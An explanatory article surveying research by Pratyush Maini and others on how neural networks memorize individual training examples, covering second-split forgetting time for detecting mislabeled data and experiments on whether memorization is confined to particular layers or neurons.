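# Pratyush Maini's research on how neural networks memorize individual examples

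## What does it mean for a network to memorize an example?

Pratyush Maini is a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and a founding member of the company DatologyAI. Part of his research concerns memorization, which happens when a neural network gets a training example right only because that example was in its training set. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022), written with Saurabh Garg, Zachary Lipton and Zico Kolter, is about distinguishing the reasons an example is hard to learn. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), written with Michael Mozer, Hanie Sedghi, Chiyuan Zhang, Lipton and Kolter, examines where in a network memorization occurs. Maini then studied that question in language models in *Memorization Sinks* (2025), written with Gaurav Ghosal and Aditi Raghunathan.

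Most of the networks in the first two papers are image classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers train it on a training set, a collection of labeled examples, by adjusting the network's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers match the labels. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The parameters are arranged in layers. The first layer processes the pixels, each later layer processes the output of the one before it, and the last layer gives the answer. A network generalizes if it also does well on a test set of examples not used in training. Modern networks are usually overparametrized, meaning they have more parameters than training examples.

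### Fitting random labels

An overparametrized network has enough capacity to store its training set outright. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether ordinary training would use that capacity in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on the test set, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set and scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fit 95.2% of about a million random labels.

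The two CIFAR-10 runs differed only in their labels, so the network's size and design cannot by themselves explain why it generalized in one run and failed in the other. Classical theory suggests that any learner flexible enough to fit noise will generalize poorly, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the mismatch as a puzzle for that theory.

The experiment shows that networks can memorize, but not how much they memorize, or which examples, when most labels are correct. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied memorization further in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* by training networks on random data, but deliberately did not define the term formally.

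### Leaving one example out

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplied one. Take a training algorithm A, a training set S, and the example in it with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. The memorization score of that example is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h trained on S without example i]

Here h is the trained network. The formula uses probabilities because training is partly random. For example, the parameters start at random values, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different networks.

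Suppose that 100 networks train with a certain photograph in the training set and 95 classify it correctly. Another 100 train on the same data without the photograph, and 10 classify it correctly. The score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the first group classifies the photograph correctly almost entirely because it was in the training set. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the two figures might be 0.99 and 0.97. The score is 0.02, because the other cat pictures in the data were enough for networks to learn to classify this one. Feldman suggested counting a label as memorized when its score passes some fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

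The score, averaged over examples and datasets, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. A network that gets every training image right and 76% of new ones therefore has an average score of roughly 0.24. The average doesn't show which examples account for it. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in the survey *SoK*, warn against equating memorization with overfitting, where accuracy on unseen data starts to fall as training goes on. Memorizing particular examples can make a network more accurate on new data.

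For a dataset of 50,000 examples, estimating every score to within about 0.1 directly from the definition would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found an approximation that needs far fewer, because each run helps estimate every example's score. They trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example was therefore in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from that of the other 1,200, and they estimated its score as the difference between the two groups' accuracy on it. On ImageNet, where they used 2,000 networks, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or higher.

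### Why memorizing can help

Feldman argued that accurate learning can require a share that large, even though it looks like a defect. His argument starts from the observation that a class is a mixture of groups. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, in close-up, in foliage and in the sky. A few of these groups are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail.

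In a dataset of n examples, some groups will appear exactly once. If such a group makes up about one in n of all pictures, memorizing its single example helps, because the network will then probably get other members of the group right. If the example is an outlier with almost nothing else like it, memorizing it doesn't help. An algorithm can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorize the outliers too in order to get the benefit.

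Feldman turned this into a bound on the error of any learning algorithm:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off training examples that the algorithm gets wrong)

Each missed example adds τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] to the error, where α is the frequency of a group. A group of frequency α turns up exactly once in n draws with probability proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the groups that turn up once. In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 groups and 50,000 samples, and the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are the only one from their group, and an algorithm that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

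If a mislabeled picture belongs to a common group, the rest of the group already shows the correct label, so memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. A network that memorizes useful one-off examples also memorizes one-offs with wrong labels, because nothing else in the data shows that those labels are wrong. Memorizing them doesn't improve the network's accuracy.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets. The best evidence on this comes from Feldman and Zhang, who looked for pairs of one memorized training image and one test image that networks got right noticeably more often when the training image was present. In CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs. Retraining without the training images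 from these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, and nearly all of the loss fell on the paired test images, as the theory predicts. Some of this benefit is an artifact, because the pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which reflect how people assembled the dataset more than they reflect rare groups. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and in those pairs the two images usually looked alike without coming from the same series.

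### Four kinds of hard example

Researchers often speak of "hard" examples as if they were one thing. In the work that follows it pays to keep four kinds apart.

A mislabeled example has the wrong label, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". In experiments, researchers usually introduce the error deliberately by switching the label at random to another class.

A rare example, such as the only picture of a certain bird species, has the right label but comes from a group with very few members in the data.

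A complex example has the right label and belongs to a common group, but that group is harder to learn than the others. Maini and colleagues created such examples in 2022 by merging CIFAR-10 with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the merged data, a photograph of a truck is complex and a handwritten 7 is simple, although there are thousands of both.

An atypical example is a correctly labeled one that networks tend to get wrong unless they have trained on it. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) found such examples in the bird class of CIFAR-10, where networks mistake birds flying against a blue background for airplanes. An example can easily be both rare and atypical, since rarity depends on the data and atypicality on how networks behave.

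Mislabeled examples are the obvious choice for studying memorization with little compute. Researchers can corrupt some of the labels, commonly 10%, and train the network once, whereas even Feldman and Zhang's shortcut takes thousands of training runs. If the network then classifies a cat mislabeled "dog" as a dog, it must have memorized the label, because the other examples provide no basis for that answer.

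A network might well handle a randomly mislabeled picture differently from a correctly labeled picture of a rare bird, because only the wrong label contradicts what the network learns from the rest of the data. Random errors also differ from natural labeling errors, which in benchmark datasets occur mostly on unusual pictures. Maini and colleagues conceded in 2023 that mislabeled examples embody "a very strong notion of memorization", and they repeated their layer-level tests on atypical examples with correct labels.

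### Learning speed and forgetting events

Maini's two papers each tested a belief that was common at the time. The 2022 paper tested the idea that you can identify the examples that matter by watching a network learn. In the simplest version, an example counts as hard if the epoch from which the network always classifies it correctly comes late in training.

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted "forgetting events", in which a network that had classified an example correctly gets it wrong at the next check. To save computation, they checked each example only when it came up for training, so their counts are lower bounds. On MNIST, 91.7% of the examples were "unforgettable", meaning that the network learned them and never misclassified them afterward in any of five runs, compared with 31.3% on CIFAR-10.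 The unforgettable pictures showed their class plainly, such as a plane against a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones included a truck on a brown background. When the researchers changed 20% of the labels at random, the mislabeled examples were forgotten the most, and none were unforgettable. The ranking of examples by how often they were forgotten was stable, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs from different random starts.

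So the count does reflect something real about the examples, but the oddly photographed truck and the mislabeled picture both rank near the top. Maini and colleagues objected that measures of this sort give similar scores to examples that are hard for different reasons. By Feldman's argument the difference matters, since a practitioner who deletes the hardest examples to get rid of bad labels may also delete useful rare ones. Maini and colleagues proposed an alternative, second-split forgetting time, which measures how soon a network forgets an example when its training continues on other data.

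### The last-layer hypothesis

The 2023 paper challenged the belief that networks memorize examples in their last layer or last few layers. Two lines of research had made this belief plausible.

The first was Baldock and colleagues' work on prediction depth, which measures how far into a network an answer is settled. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers. At each layer, the researchers found the 30 training images whose lists were most similar to the image's and took a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this vote, and the vote at every later layer, agrees with the network's final answer. For example, if a hypothetical five-layer network's final answer is "bird", and the votes from layer 0 (the raw pixels) to layer 5 are airplane, airplane, bird, airplane, bird, bird, then the prediction depth is 4. The "bird" vote at layer 2 does not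 count because the vote at layer 3 is "airplane".

Clear, typical pictures had low prediction depths, and confusing or mislabeled ones had high depths. In one experiment the researchers randomized 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels. The votes in earlier layers tended to put the mislabeled images in their original, correct classes, and the votes switched to the wrong labels only in later layers. Baldock and colleagues linked this to an existing phrase, "early layers generalize while later layers memorize". Their method shows where an answer becomes readable, but the parameters that produce the answer may be in different layers. A small change in an early layer might not affect the votes until several layers later.

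Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, reached a similar view using geometry. If a layer turns each image into a list of 500 numbers, that list is a point in 500-dimensional space, and the images of one class form a cloud of points. The smaller and more compact the clouds are, the easier they are to separate with flat surfaces. The researchers shuffled some of the labels in CIFAR-100, trained networks until they had memorized the shuffled labels, and then measured how separable the clouds were at every layer. For the images with shuffled labels, they did this twice, grouping the images once by their true classes and once by the labels used in training. In the early layers, the images still clustered by true class. Late in the network, the clouds for the random labels quite abruptly became separable, and those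 for the true classes became hard to separate again.

They explain the early layers' behavior by how corrections to the parameters add up during training. Correctly labeled images of a class share features, so at the start of training their corrections point in similar directions and accumulate. Images that share only a random label produce corrections that largely cancel.

Stephenson and colleagues also intervened on the network, which gives stronger evidence than measurement alone. They took a network that had memorized the shuffled labels after 1,000 epochs and reset one layer at a time to its parameters from an earlier epoch. Resetting only the last convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image for local patterns) brought test accuracy back to more than 90% of the best level reached during training, even though three later layers were unchanged. But recovering accuracy on new images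 doesn't show that the network lost the memorized labels. Finding out which layers those labels depend on requires tracking accuracy on the mislabeled examples separately.

If memorization were confined to a few late layers, developers could easily remedy it by restraining or resetting those layers and leaving the rest of the network alone. Feldman and Zhang had already reported evidence against this hypothesis. When Maini and colleagues tested it directly, they found that memorization was spread over many layers and that the prediction on any one memorized example depended on few neurons, the individual units that make up a layer.

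## Can forgetting tell a wrong label from a rare example?

Maini and colleagues designed second-split forgetting time (SSFT) to distinguish mislabeled examples from rare ones when a network learns both equally late. For example, a network might memorize a cat mislabeled "dog" and the only picture of a rare bird. The data in the second stage of training contain many cats labeled "cat", and training on them weakens the memorized "dog" label. Hardly anything in the new data resembles the bird, so training on them does little to weaken its label. The network should therefore forget the wrong label faster than the bird's label.

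### The procedure

1. Split the training set at random into two equal halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it gives the listed label for every example in A. After each epoch, record its answer on each of those examples.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone until it fits B too. After each epoch, record its answers on the examples in A again.

Most of the experiments used ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, and ran on a single consumer graphics card. Each example in A gets two numbers from these records:

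first-split learning time = the smallest t\* such that ŷᵢᵗ = yᵢ for every epoch t ≥ t\* of training on A

second-split forgetting time = the smallest t\* such that ŷᵢᵗ ≠ yᵢ for every epoch t ≥ t\* of training on B

Here yᵢ is the label in the training set, right or wrong, and ŷᵢᵗ is the network's answer after epoch t. So for the cat mislabeled "dog", the answer "dog" counts as correct.

Suppose the network's answers for this cat during training on A are cat, cat, dog, cat, dog, dog. The learning time is 5, because the network answers "dog" from the fifth epoch on. During training on B, the answers are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat. The SSFT is 4 rather than 2, because the network went back to "dog" in the third epoch. If it had still answered "dog" at the end, the example would count as never forgotten.

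### Three controlled tests

Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in each half of CIFAR-10 to a random wrong class. Many mislabeled images had the same learning time as correctly labeled ones. During training on the second half, the network quickly forgot the mislabeled images but never forgot a large share of the correctly labeled ones.

The next test, on complexity, used the merged MNIST and CIFAR-10 data. Each of four labels covered one digit and one kind of photograph (horses, airplanes, dogs or frogs), and the researchers again mislabeled 10% of the images. The network learned many correctly labeled photographs as slowly as the mislabeled images, but SSFT clearly separated the two groups.

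Rarity was harder to isolate. The researchers first tried an existing collection of photographs sorted by viewpoint, in which buses seen from the rear, for example, are uncommon. A view's frequency did not correlate strongly with how fast the network learned it, perhaps because a rare view can still be simple. So they built a dataset with controlled frequencies from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 superclasses of five. Maple, oak, palm, pine and willow, for example, are all trees. In each superclass they kept 500 images of one subclass and 250, 125, 64 and about 32 of the others, and they trained the network to name only the superclass. They averaged the results over 20 random versions, varying which subclasses were common and which images they kept. Learning time correlated strongly with subgroup size, while SSFT barely correlated with it.

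This suggests that deleting early-forgotten examples would not hurt small subgroups much more than large ones. It is weaker evidence about one-off examples, because even the smallest subgroups had about 16 images in each half, so the network kept training on similar pictures during the second stage.

The direct evidence on one-off examples comes from artificial data, in which some groups had only a handful of members in both halves together. There the network forgot mislabeled points quickly, rare points slowly and complex points never. On a poster for the paper, Maini and colleagues summarize the overall pattern:

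| Kind of example | Learned | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | early | never |
| Complex | late | never |
| Rare | late | late |
| Mislabeled | late | fast |

### Film reviews, horses and airplanes

The effect also appears in text. Maini and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on one half of SST-2 and then the other. SST-2 is a set of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. They list ten first-half sentences that the model had forgotten by the third epoch on the second half, and all ten have the wrong label. For example, "Lacks depth" is labeled positive, and "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" is labeled negative. The list illustrates the effect but doesn't measure how often sentences forgotten early are mislabeled.

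Another experiment shows that forgetting doesn't always distinguish wrong labels from rare examples. The researchers trained a network to distinguish horses from airplanes, and the pictures it forgot earliest included correctly labeled airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The network had apparently relied on the background to tell the two apart, and these pictures were exceptions to the usual pattern.

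Maini and colleagues present this as a use of SSFT, because a developer can spot a shortcut by looking at the early-forgotten pictures. But a network can also forget an atypical example as fast as a mislabeled one if the rest of the data favors a different answer. They noticed the same difficulty on CIFAR-10 as a whole, where the early-forgotten images were more mixed than on MNIST.

### Ranking examples by suspicion

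The researchers compared SSFT with other scores by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random mislabeled example as more suspect than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results with 10% label noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. Cumulative learning accuracy counts the epochs in which the network gets an example right during training on the first half. Cumulative learning confidence adds up the probability the network assigns to the example's label over that training.

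| Score | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-split learning time | 0.740 | 0.834 | 0.700 |
| Cumulative learning accuracy | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.899 |
| Cumulative learning confidence | 0.947 | 0.786 | 0.860 |
| Number of forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.781 | 0.300 |
| SSFT | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.865 |
| Cumulative accuracy on the second split | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.885 |
| Learning and forgetting ranks combined | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.926 |

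Cumulative learning confidence scores slightly higher than SSFT on CIFAR-10 (0.947 against 0.938), and cumulative learning accuracy scores higher than SSFT on CIFAR-100 (0.899 against 0.865). This contradicts the caption to these results, where Maini and colleagues write that SSFT outperforms the alternative baselines on all datasets. The case for combining learning and forgetting is stronger, because the joint score, which uses an example's rank in both, is the best on all three datasets.

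Counting forgetting events did worse than guessing on CIFAR-100, although Toneva and colleagues had found that networks forget mislabeled examples most often. Maini and colleagues suggest that a network may learn mislabeled examples so late that it has little time left to forget them.

### Deleting the early-forgotten examples

Maini and colleagues also tested whether deleting the flagged examples improves test accuracy. They deleted growing numbers of CIFAR-10 training images and retrained the model each time.

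With label noise, deleting the earliest-forgotten images raised test accuracy, while deleting the latest-learned images did little better than deleting at random. Without label noise, deleting the latest-learned images hurt accuracy more than random deletion did, which fits Feldman's argument that some hard examples are worth memorizing. Deleting the earliest-forgotten images instead hurt accuracy less than random deletion did, so removing correctly labeled images that SSFT flags tends to do little harm.

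The researchers also generated 50,000 images in the style of CIFAR-10 with a GAN (generative adversarial network), an older type of image generator, and used another network to label them. Deleting the most easily forgotten images raised accuracy on the real test set by up to 10%. For images from a diffusion model, a newer type of generator, the gain was under 2%, perhaps because those images were already closer to typical CIFAR-10 pictures. In these experiments, the second half could be real, clean CIFAR-10 images. That gave SSFT an advantage over scores based only on the generated data, and Maini and colleagues credit this advantage for much of the method's success.

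### Why the wrong label goes first

Maini and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for overparametrized linear models. There are two classes, +1 and −1. The model multiplies each coordinate of an input x by a weight, adds up the products, and answers with the sign of the total, written w · x. The margin of an example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ is

aᵢ = yᵢ(w · xᵢ)

The model gives the listed label when the margin is positive.

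Every input is the mean of its group plus random noise. The mean is μ in k coordinates that belong to that group and zero in all the others. On average, two examples from the same group overlap by k·μ², and two examples from different groups have zero overlap. The first half of the data contains two large groups, one mislabeled example from one of them, and one rare example from a third group. The second half contains only correctly labeled examples from the two large groups.

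During the second stage, each second-half example j adds a multiple βⱼ of itself to the weights, with the sign of its label. The margins of the mislabeled example (m) and the rare example (r) become

aₘ = log T + cₘ + ξₘ − k·μ²·B₁

aᵣ = log T + cᵣ + ξᵣ

T is the number of epochs of training on the first half, and log T is roughly the margin that both examples start with. cₘ and cᵣ are small remainders from the first stage. The second-half examples contribute the noise terms ξₘ and ξᵣ, which average out to zero. B₁ is the sum of βⱼ over the second-half examples in the mislabeled example's true group, and it grows from zero as training continues.

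Each of those examples lowers the mislabeled example's margin because it overlaps with that example and has the opposite label. No second-half example shares the rare example's coordinates, so the rare example's margin changes only through noise.

Suppose log T = 5 and k·μ² = 10, and ignore the noise and the remainders. Both margins start at 5. When B₁ reaches 0.5, the mislabeled margin is 5 − 10 × 0.5 = 0, and the rare margin is still 5. With slightly more training, the model assigns the mislabeled example to its true class and still gets the rare one right.

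The noise grows during training, so the model may eventually forget the rare example too. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, at some point the model has forgotten the wrong label but still classifies the rare example correctly. If the signal takes up a fixed share of the coordinates, this probability approaches 1 as the number of coordinates grows. After unlimited training, the influence of the first half vanishes. The model then gives the mislabeled example its true class, but it classifies the rare example at chance because the second half contains no information about that example's group.

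In this theory, complex groups have a weaker signal, μ/λ with λ greater than 1, and therefore a lower signal-to-noise ratio. (The paper's main text misprints this as "higher" at one point, but the appendix is correct.) The model doesn't forget complex examples because the second half contains many others from the same group with the same label.

The proof assumes that the second half has no wrong labels, but in the experiments on label noise, 10% of the labels in each half are wrong. The wrong labels in the second half probably weaken the effect without reversing it, because about nine in ten cats there are still labeled "cat".

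### Where the method breaks down

The formula for the mislabeled margin also implies that SSFT should fail when a mislabeled example comes from a rare group. The second half then contains almost nothing from the example's true group, so B₁ stays close to zero and the network keeps the wrong label. Maini and colleagues confirmed this on their artificial data. The network forgot mislabeled members of rare groups about as slowly as correctly labeled rare examples, and it generally had not switched to the true class by the end of training.

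Because of this limit, the experiments may make SSFT look better than it would on real errors. Random label changes fall mostly on common groups, because most examples belong to them, whereas natural errors are more likely on unusual pictures.

The method also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. If the rate in the second stage is very low, an overparametrized network can fit the second half of the data while forgetting almost nothing from the first, so SSFT can't separate the examples. If the rate is very high, training may fail and the network may forget everything at once. Maini and colleagues found that a rate similar to the first stage's usually works, although they used a tenth of that rate for CIFAR-100.

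At suitable rates, SSFT is fairly stable. Its correlation between runs with different random starts was 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning time. Between architectures, the correlation was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.85 for the examples that networks forgot earliest, which are the ones a practitioner would inspect. SSFT also worked with Adam, a common alternative training algorithm, even though the network then learned many clean and mislabeled examples at the same time.

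Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, found a similar dependence on architecture when they measured the rate at which a pretrained network forgets examples during a single run of further training. On retinal scans, the correlation of these rates was 0.45 or 0.59 between two runs of the same architecture, depending on the architecture, and 0.30 between a convolutional network and a transformer.

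SSFT also needs a second set of data. One pass scores only half of the examples, and scoring the rest means repeating the procedure with the halves swapped. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), a benchmark of methods for finding hard examples, left SSFT out because it requires further training on separate data.

### Later tests and rivals

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) reran SSFT as a baseline in *Towards Memorization Estimation* and closely reproduced the original results. With 10% label noise, SSFT reached an AUC of 0.936 on CIFAR-10 and 0.866 on CIFAR-100. Confident learning, an established method that trains several networks, scored lower, at 0.855 and 0.854.

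Two other scores did better still. Both use the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is far from the label. Loss curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the input changes slightly, reached 0.982 and 0.989. Cumulative sample loss, which Ravikumar and colleagues proposed, adds up an example's loss over all of training. It reached 0.987 and 0.990 with no extra computation, whereas SSFT roughly doubles the computation needed for training. It also did better at finding 250 duplicate images that the researchers had added to CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.982 against 0.849 for SSFT.

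These results weaken the case for a second stage of training if the aim is only to find random errors, but they don't show whether cumulative sample loss can distinguish mislabeled examples from rare ones. In a dataset of 50,000 images with 10% label noise, a score could rank 450 valuable rare images above all 5,000 mislabeled ones and still have an AUC of 0.99 if it made no other mistakes. Cumulative sample loss may have this problem, because it had a correlation of 0.79 on CIFAR-100 with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores, which can be high for both rare and mislabeled examples. A more direct test would be to delete the images with the highest loss and retrain, as Maini and colleagues did with SSFT.

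*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* describes loss curvature as compatible with SSFT. More recent work has mostly looked for signals that take less compute and need only a single run. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* reports state-of-the-art detection of mislabeled examples with a score that is about ten times faster to compute than cumulative sample loss.

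*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) also tries to separate mislabeled images from hard but correctly labeled ones. One comparison uses two pictures of moles, a hard one with the right label and one mislabeled as melanoma. The network's uncertainty during training alone did not reliably distinguish them, so the researchers also tracked whether the network's prediction agreed with the given label. On hard, correctly labeled images, the network alternated between agreeing and disagreeing with the label, while on mislabeled images it mostly kept disagreeing.

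## Where in a trained network does memorization sit?

Second-split forgetting helps identify the examples a network has memorized, but not the parameters that hold them. In 2023, Maini and colleagues looked for those parameters to test the last-layer hypothesis. They trained ResNet-9, the much deeper ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each network trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, MNIST or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, mostly with 10% label noise. They first ran three tests on whole layers, then searched among individual neurons.

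### Gradient accounting

At each training step, the computer works out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient, and it determines how training adjusts the parameters. In any layer l, it is the sum of two parts:

gₗ = gₗ(clean examples) + gₗ(mislabeled examples)

Maini and colleagues measured the length, or norm, of each part. No layer stood out, though the mislabeled part should have been unusually large in the last layers if memorization happened there. In every layer, the mislabeled 10% of the images contributed about as much as the clean 90%. The researchers infer that a mislabeled image affects the parameters about ten times as strongly as a clean one. Even at 1% label noise, the mislabeled part was only slightly smaller than the clean part.

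The two parts also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients with the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below −0.75 in all layers for most of epochs 10 to 30. According to the paper, this is when the network learns the wrong labels. At a cosine of −0.75, two gradients of length 1 have a sum of length √(1 + 1 − 1.5) ≈ 0.71, so they partly cancel. Maini and colleagues conclude that memorizing wrong labels may interfere with learning the clean ones. They add that two gradients can oppose each other across a whole layer even if they don't at every neuron in it.

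This test provides little evidence about where memorization sits. When the full gradient of a layer is close to zero, the two parts of that gradient must have nearly equal lengths and opposite directions, whatever the layer does. The pattern may therefore partly reflect the balance that training reaches in every layer.

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, found that a related gradient method for locating memorization does better than guessing but often picks the wrong layer. They trained 12-layer language models so that only two known layers could learn from wrongly labeled data, then checked whether different methods found those layers. The gradient method's top-ranked layer was one of the two just over 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

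### Rewinding one layer

For the second test, Maini and colleagues saved the network's parameters after every epoch. They then reset the finished network's layers, one at a time, to their parameters from an earlier epoch, as Stephenson and colleagues had done, but measured accuracy separately on the clean and mislabeled training images.

Until epoch 30, the networks gave the assigned wrong label for fewer than 20% of the mislabeled images. (This fits poorly with the paper's statement that the networks learn these labels between epochs 10 and 30.) Yet resetting a late layer of the finished network to its state from before epoch 30 barely reduced accuracy on these images. Most of what that layer had learned since then was therefore not needed for that accuracy.

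Rewinding some other layers did more damage, and these critical layers varied with the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50, the third of four groups of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The fourth group is the last before the output layer, so late layers can matter in some cases, but the results contradict a general rule that memorization happens there.

Rewinding has two weaknesses as a way to locate memorization. The layers that were critical for mislabeled images were also critical for clean ones, so rewinding them may simply damage the network. Layers also learn at different speeds. If a layer has mostly settled by epoch 20, restoring its weights from that epoch changes little, so the layer will look unimportant. Maini and colleagues designed the third test partly to avoid this problem.

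### Retraining one layer on clean data

In this test, they reset one layer to its random starting values, froze the rest of the network, and retrained the layer for up to 20 epochs on the clean images only. They then checked whether the network still gave the mislabeled images their wrong labels, even though they had left those images out of the retraining.

Most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, could each be replaced with a new layer trained on correctly labeled examples, and the network still predicted the memorized wrong labels nearly 100% of the time. Suppose the network has memorized a cat mislabeled "dog", and the other layers process this picture in a way that makes it resemble a dog internally. The new layer learns from correctly labeled dogs to produce "dog" for that internal pattern, so it does the same for the cat. The other layers already held enough information to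 produce the wrong label, so the original layer was redundant for memorizing it.

If the wrong labels don't return, the layer may have been important, or it may have settled on a different solution that fits the clean images equally well. On MNIST, retraining layer 5 raised accuracy on the mislabeled images above 70% partway through, but it ended below 10%. The peak shows that a version of layer 5 trained only on clean data could support most of the wrong labels, although the final figure alone would suggest otherwise.

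In ResNet-9, every layer except 4 and 5 could be retrained to 100% accuracy on the memorized examples, so Maini and colleagues call those two layers "more important for memorization" on the project's web page. That claim is stronger than their reasoning supports, since a failure to restore the labels proves nothing. Even if they are right, neither layer is among the last few, so the exception doesn't support the last-layer hypothesis.

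### Correctly labeled examples

Random wrong labels are an extreme case, so Maini and colleagues repeated the layer tests on atypical examples without label noise. They counted an image in MNIST or CIFAR-10 as atypical if its consistency score was below 0.5. This existing measure estimates how reliably networks classify an example they haven't trained on.

The results were similar. Atypical images contributed about as much gradient as the far more numerous typical ones, and rewinding again pointed to several layers. The retraining test had no exceptions this time. Whichever layer of ResNet-9 the researchers retrained on typical images alone, accuracy on the atypical ones reached a high level at some point (100%, according to the paper's main text). Generalization can't explain accuracy that high, because networks usually misclassify these images when they haven't trained on them.

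Maini and colleagues conclude that memorization of atypical examples is even more dispersed than that of mislabeled ones. This comparison rests largely on layers 4 and 5, which appeared important for mislabeled images but not for atypical ones. The evidence for their importance was weak, so the safer conclusion is that no single layer was necessary for memorizing atypical examples. The researchers didn't repeat the neuron search on atypical examples, so the finding about few neurons comes only from mislabeled ones.

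### Searching for critical neurons

The layer tests don't show whether memorization is localized at a finer scale, so Maini and colleagues counted how many neurons they had to switch off to change the network's prediction on a given training image. In the convolutional layers, they treated a whole channel, the output of one pattern detector across the entire image, as one neuron.

At each step, the search picks the neuron j in layer l with the largest value of

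[∇ (loss on the chosen image − average loss on a random batch)]ₗ,ⱼ

where ∇ stands for the gradient. It sets that neuron's output to zero, recalculates, and repeats until the network no longer gives the listed label. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best single neuron each time without planning ahead, so a smaller set of neurons might also work.

Without safeguards, the search could give misleading counts. It might pick neurons that the network needs for every image, so the formula subtracts the average loss on other training images. It might also flip the network's answer through tiny, meaningless changes, so the researchers added random noise to the image and averaged the network's output over five noisy copies. They also averaged the count for each image over 30 training runs.

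They ran the search on 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabeled CIFAR-10 images in ResNet-9. Changing the prediction on a mislabeled image took 5.1 neurons on average, compared with 15.7 for a clean one. For more than 90% of the mislabeled images, fewer than 10 neurons were enough. The critical neurons were scattered over many layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image.

After the flip, average accuracy on the rest of the training set was 10% higher when the image was mislabeled than when it was clean. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons behind a memorized label matter less to the rest of the network. Part of the difference is expected, though, because switching off 5 neurons does less damage than switching off 16.

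The count can also flag wrong labels, since an image whose prediction flips after very few removals may be mislabeled. On CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise, this method reached an AUC of 0.89, slightly below the 0.93 the paper reports for SSFT.

The paper's abstract describes memorization as "often confined to a small number of neurons or channels (around 5)". That figure applies to one example at a time. The neurons for different examples can be in different places, so the network as a whole can use more than five to memorize examples.

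### Storage or a fragile prediction?

If switching off a few neurons changes the network's answer on a mislabeled example, the label isn't necessarily stored in those neurons. The network may just be less sure of it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "dog" scores 2.5 points above "cat" for a cat mislabeled as a dog, while "cat" leads by 8 for an ordinary cat. If switching off any helpful neuron cuts the lead by half a point, the first lead is gone after 5 neurons and the second after 16. This matches the pattern in the experiment without assuming that the wrong label is stored in particular neurons.

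Some evidence supports this reading. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on four-digit addition with 5% wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. After a four-layer model had memorized the wrong answers, they read off the first digit each layer would predict for those problems. At the second-to-last layer, the digit matched the correct sum for about 50% of the problems and the memorized answer for about 10%. At the last layer, nearly all matched the memorized answer. So the model still worked toward the correct sum and then overrode it. A memorized answer of this kind has to outweigh a competing correct one, which could make it easier to disrupt.

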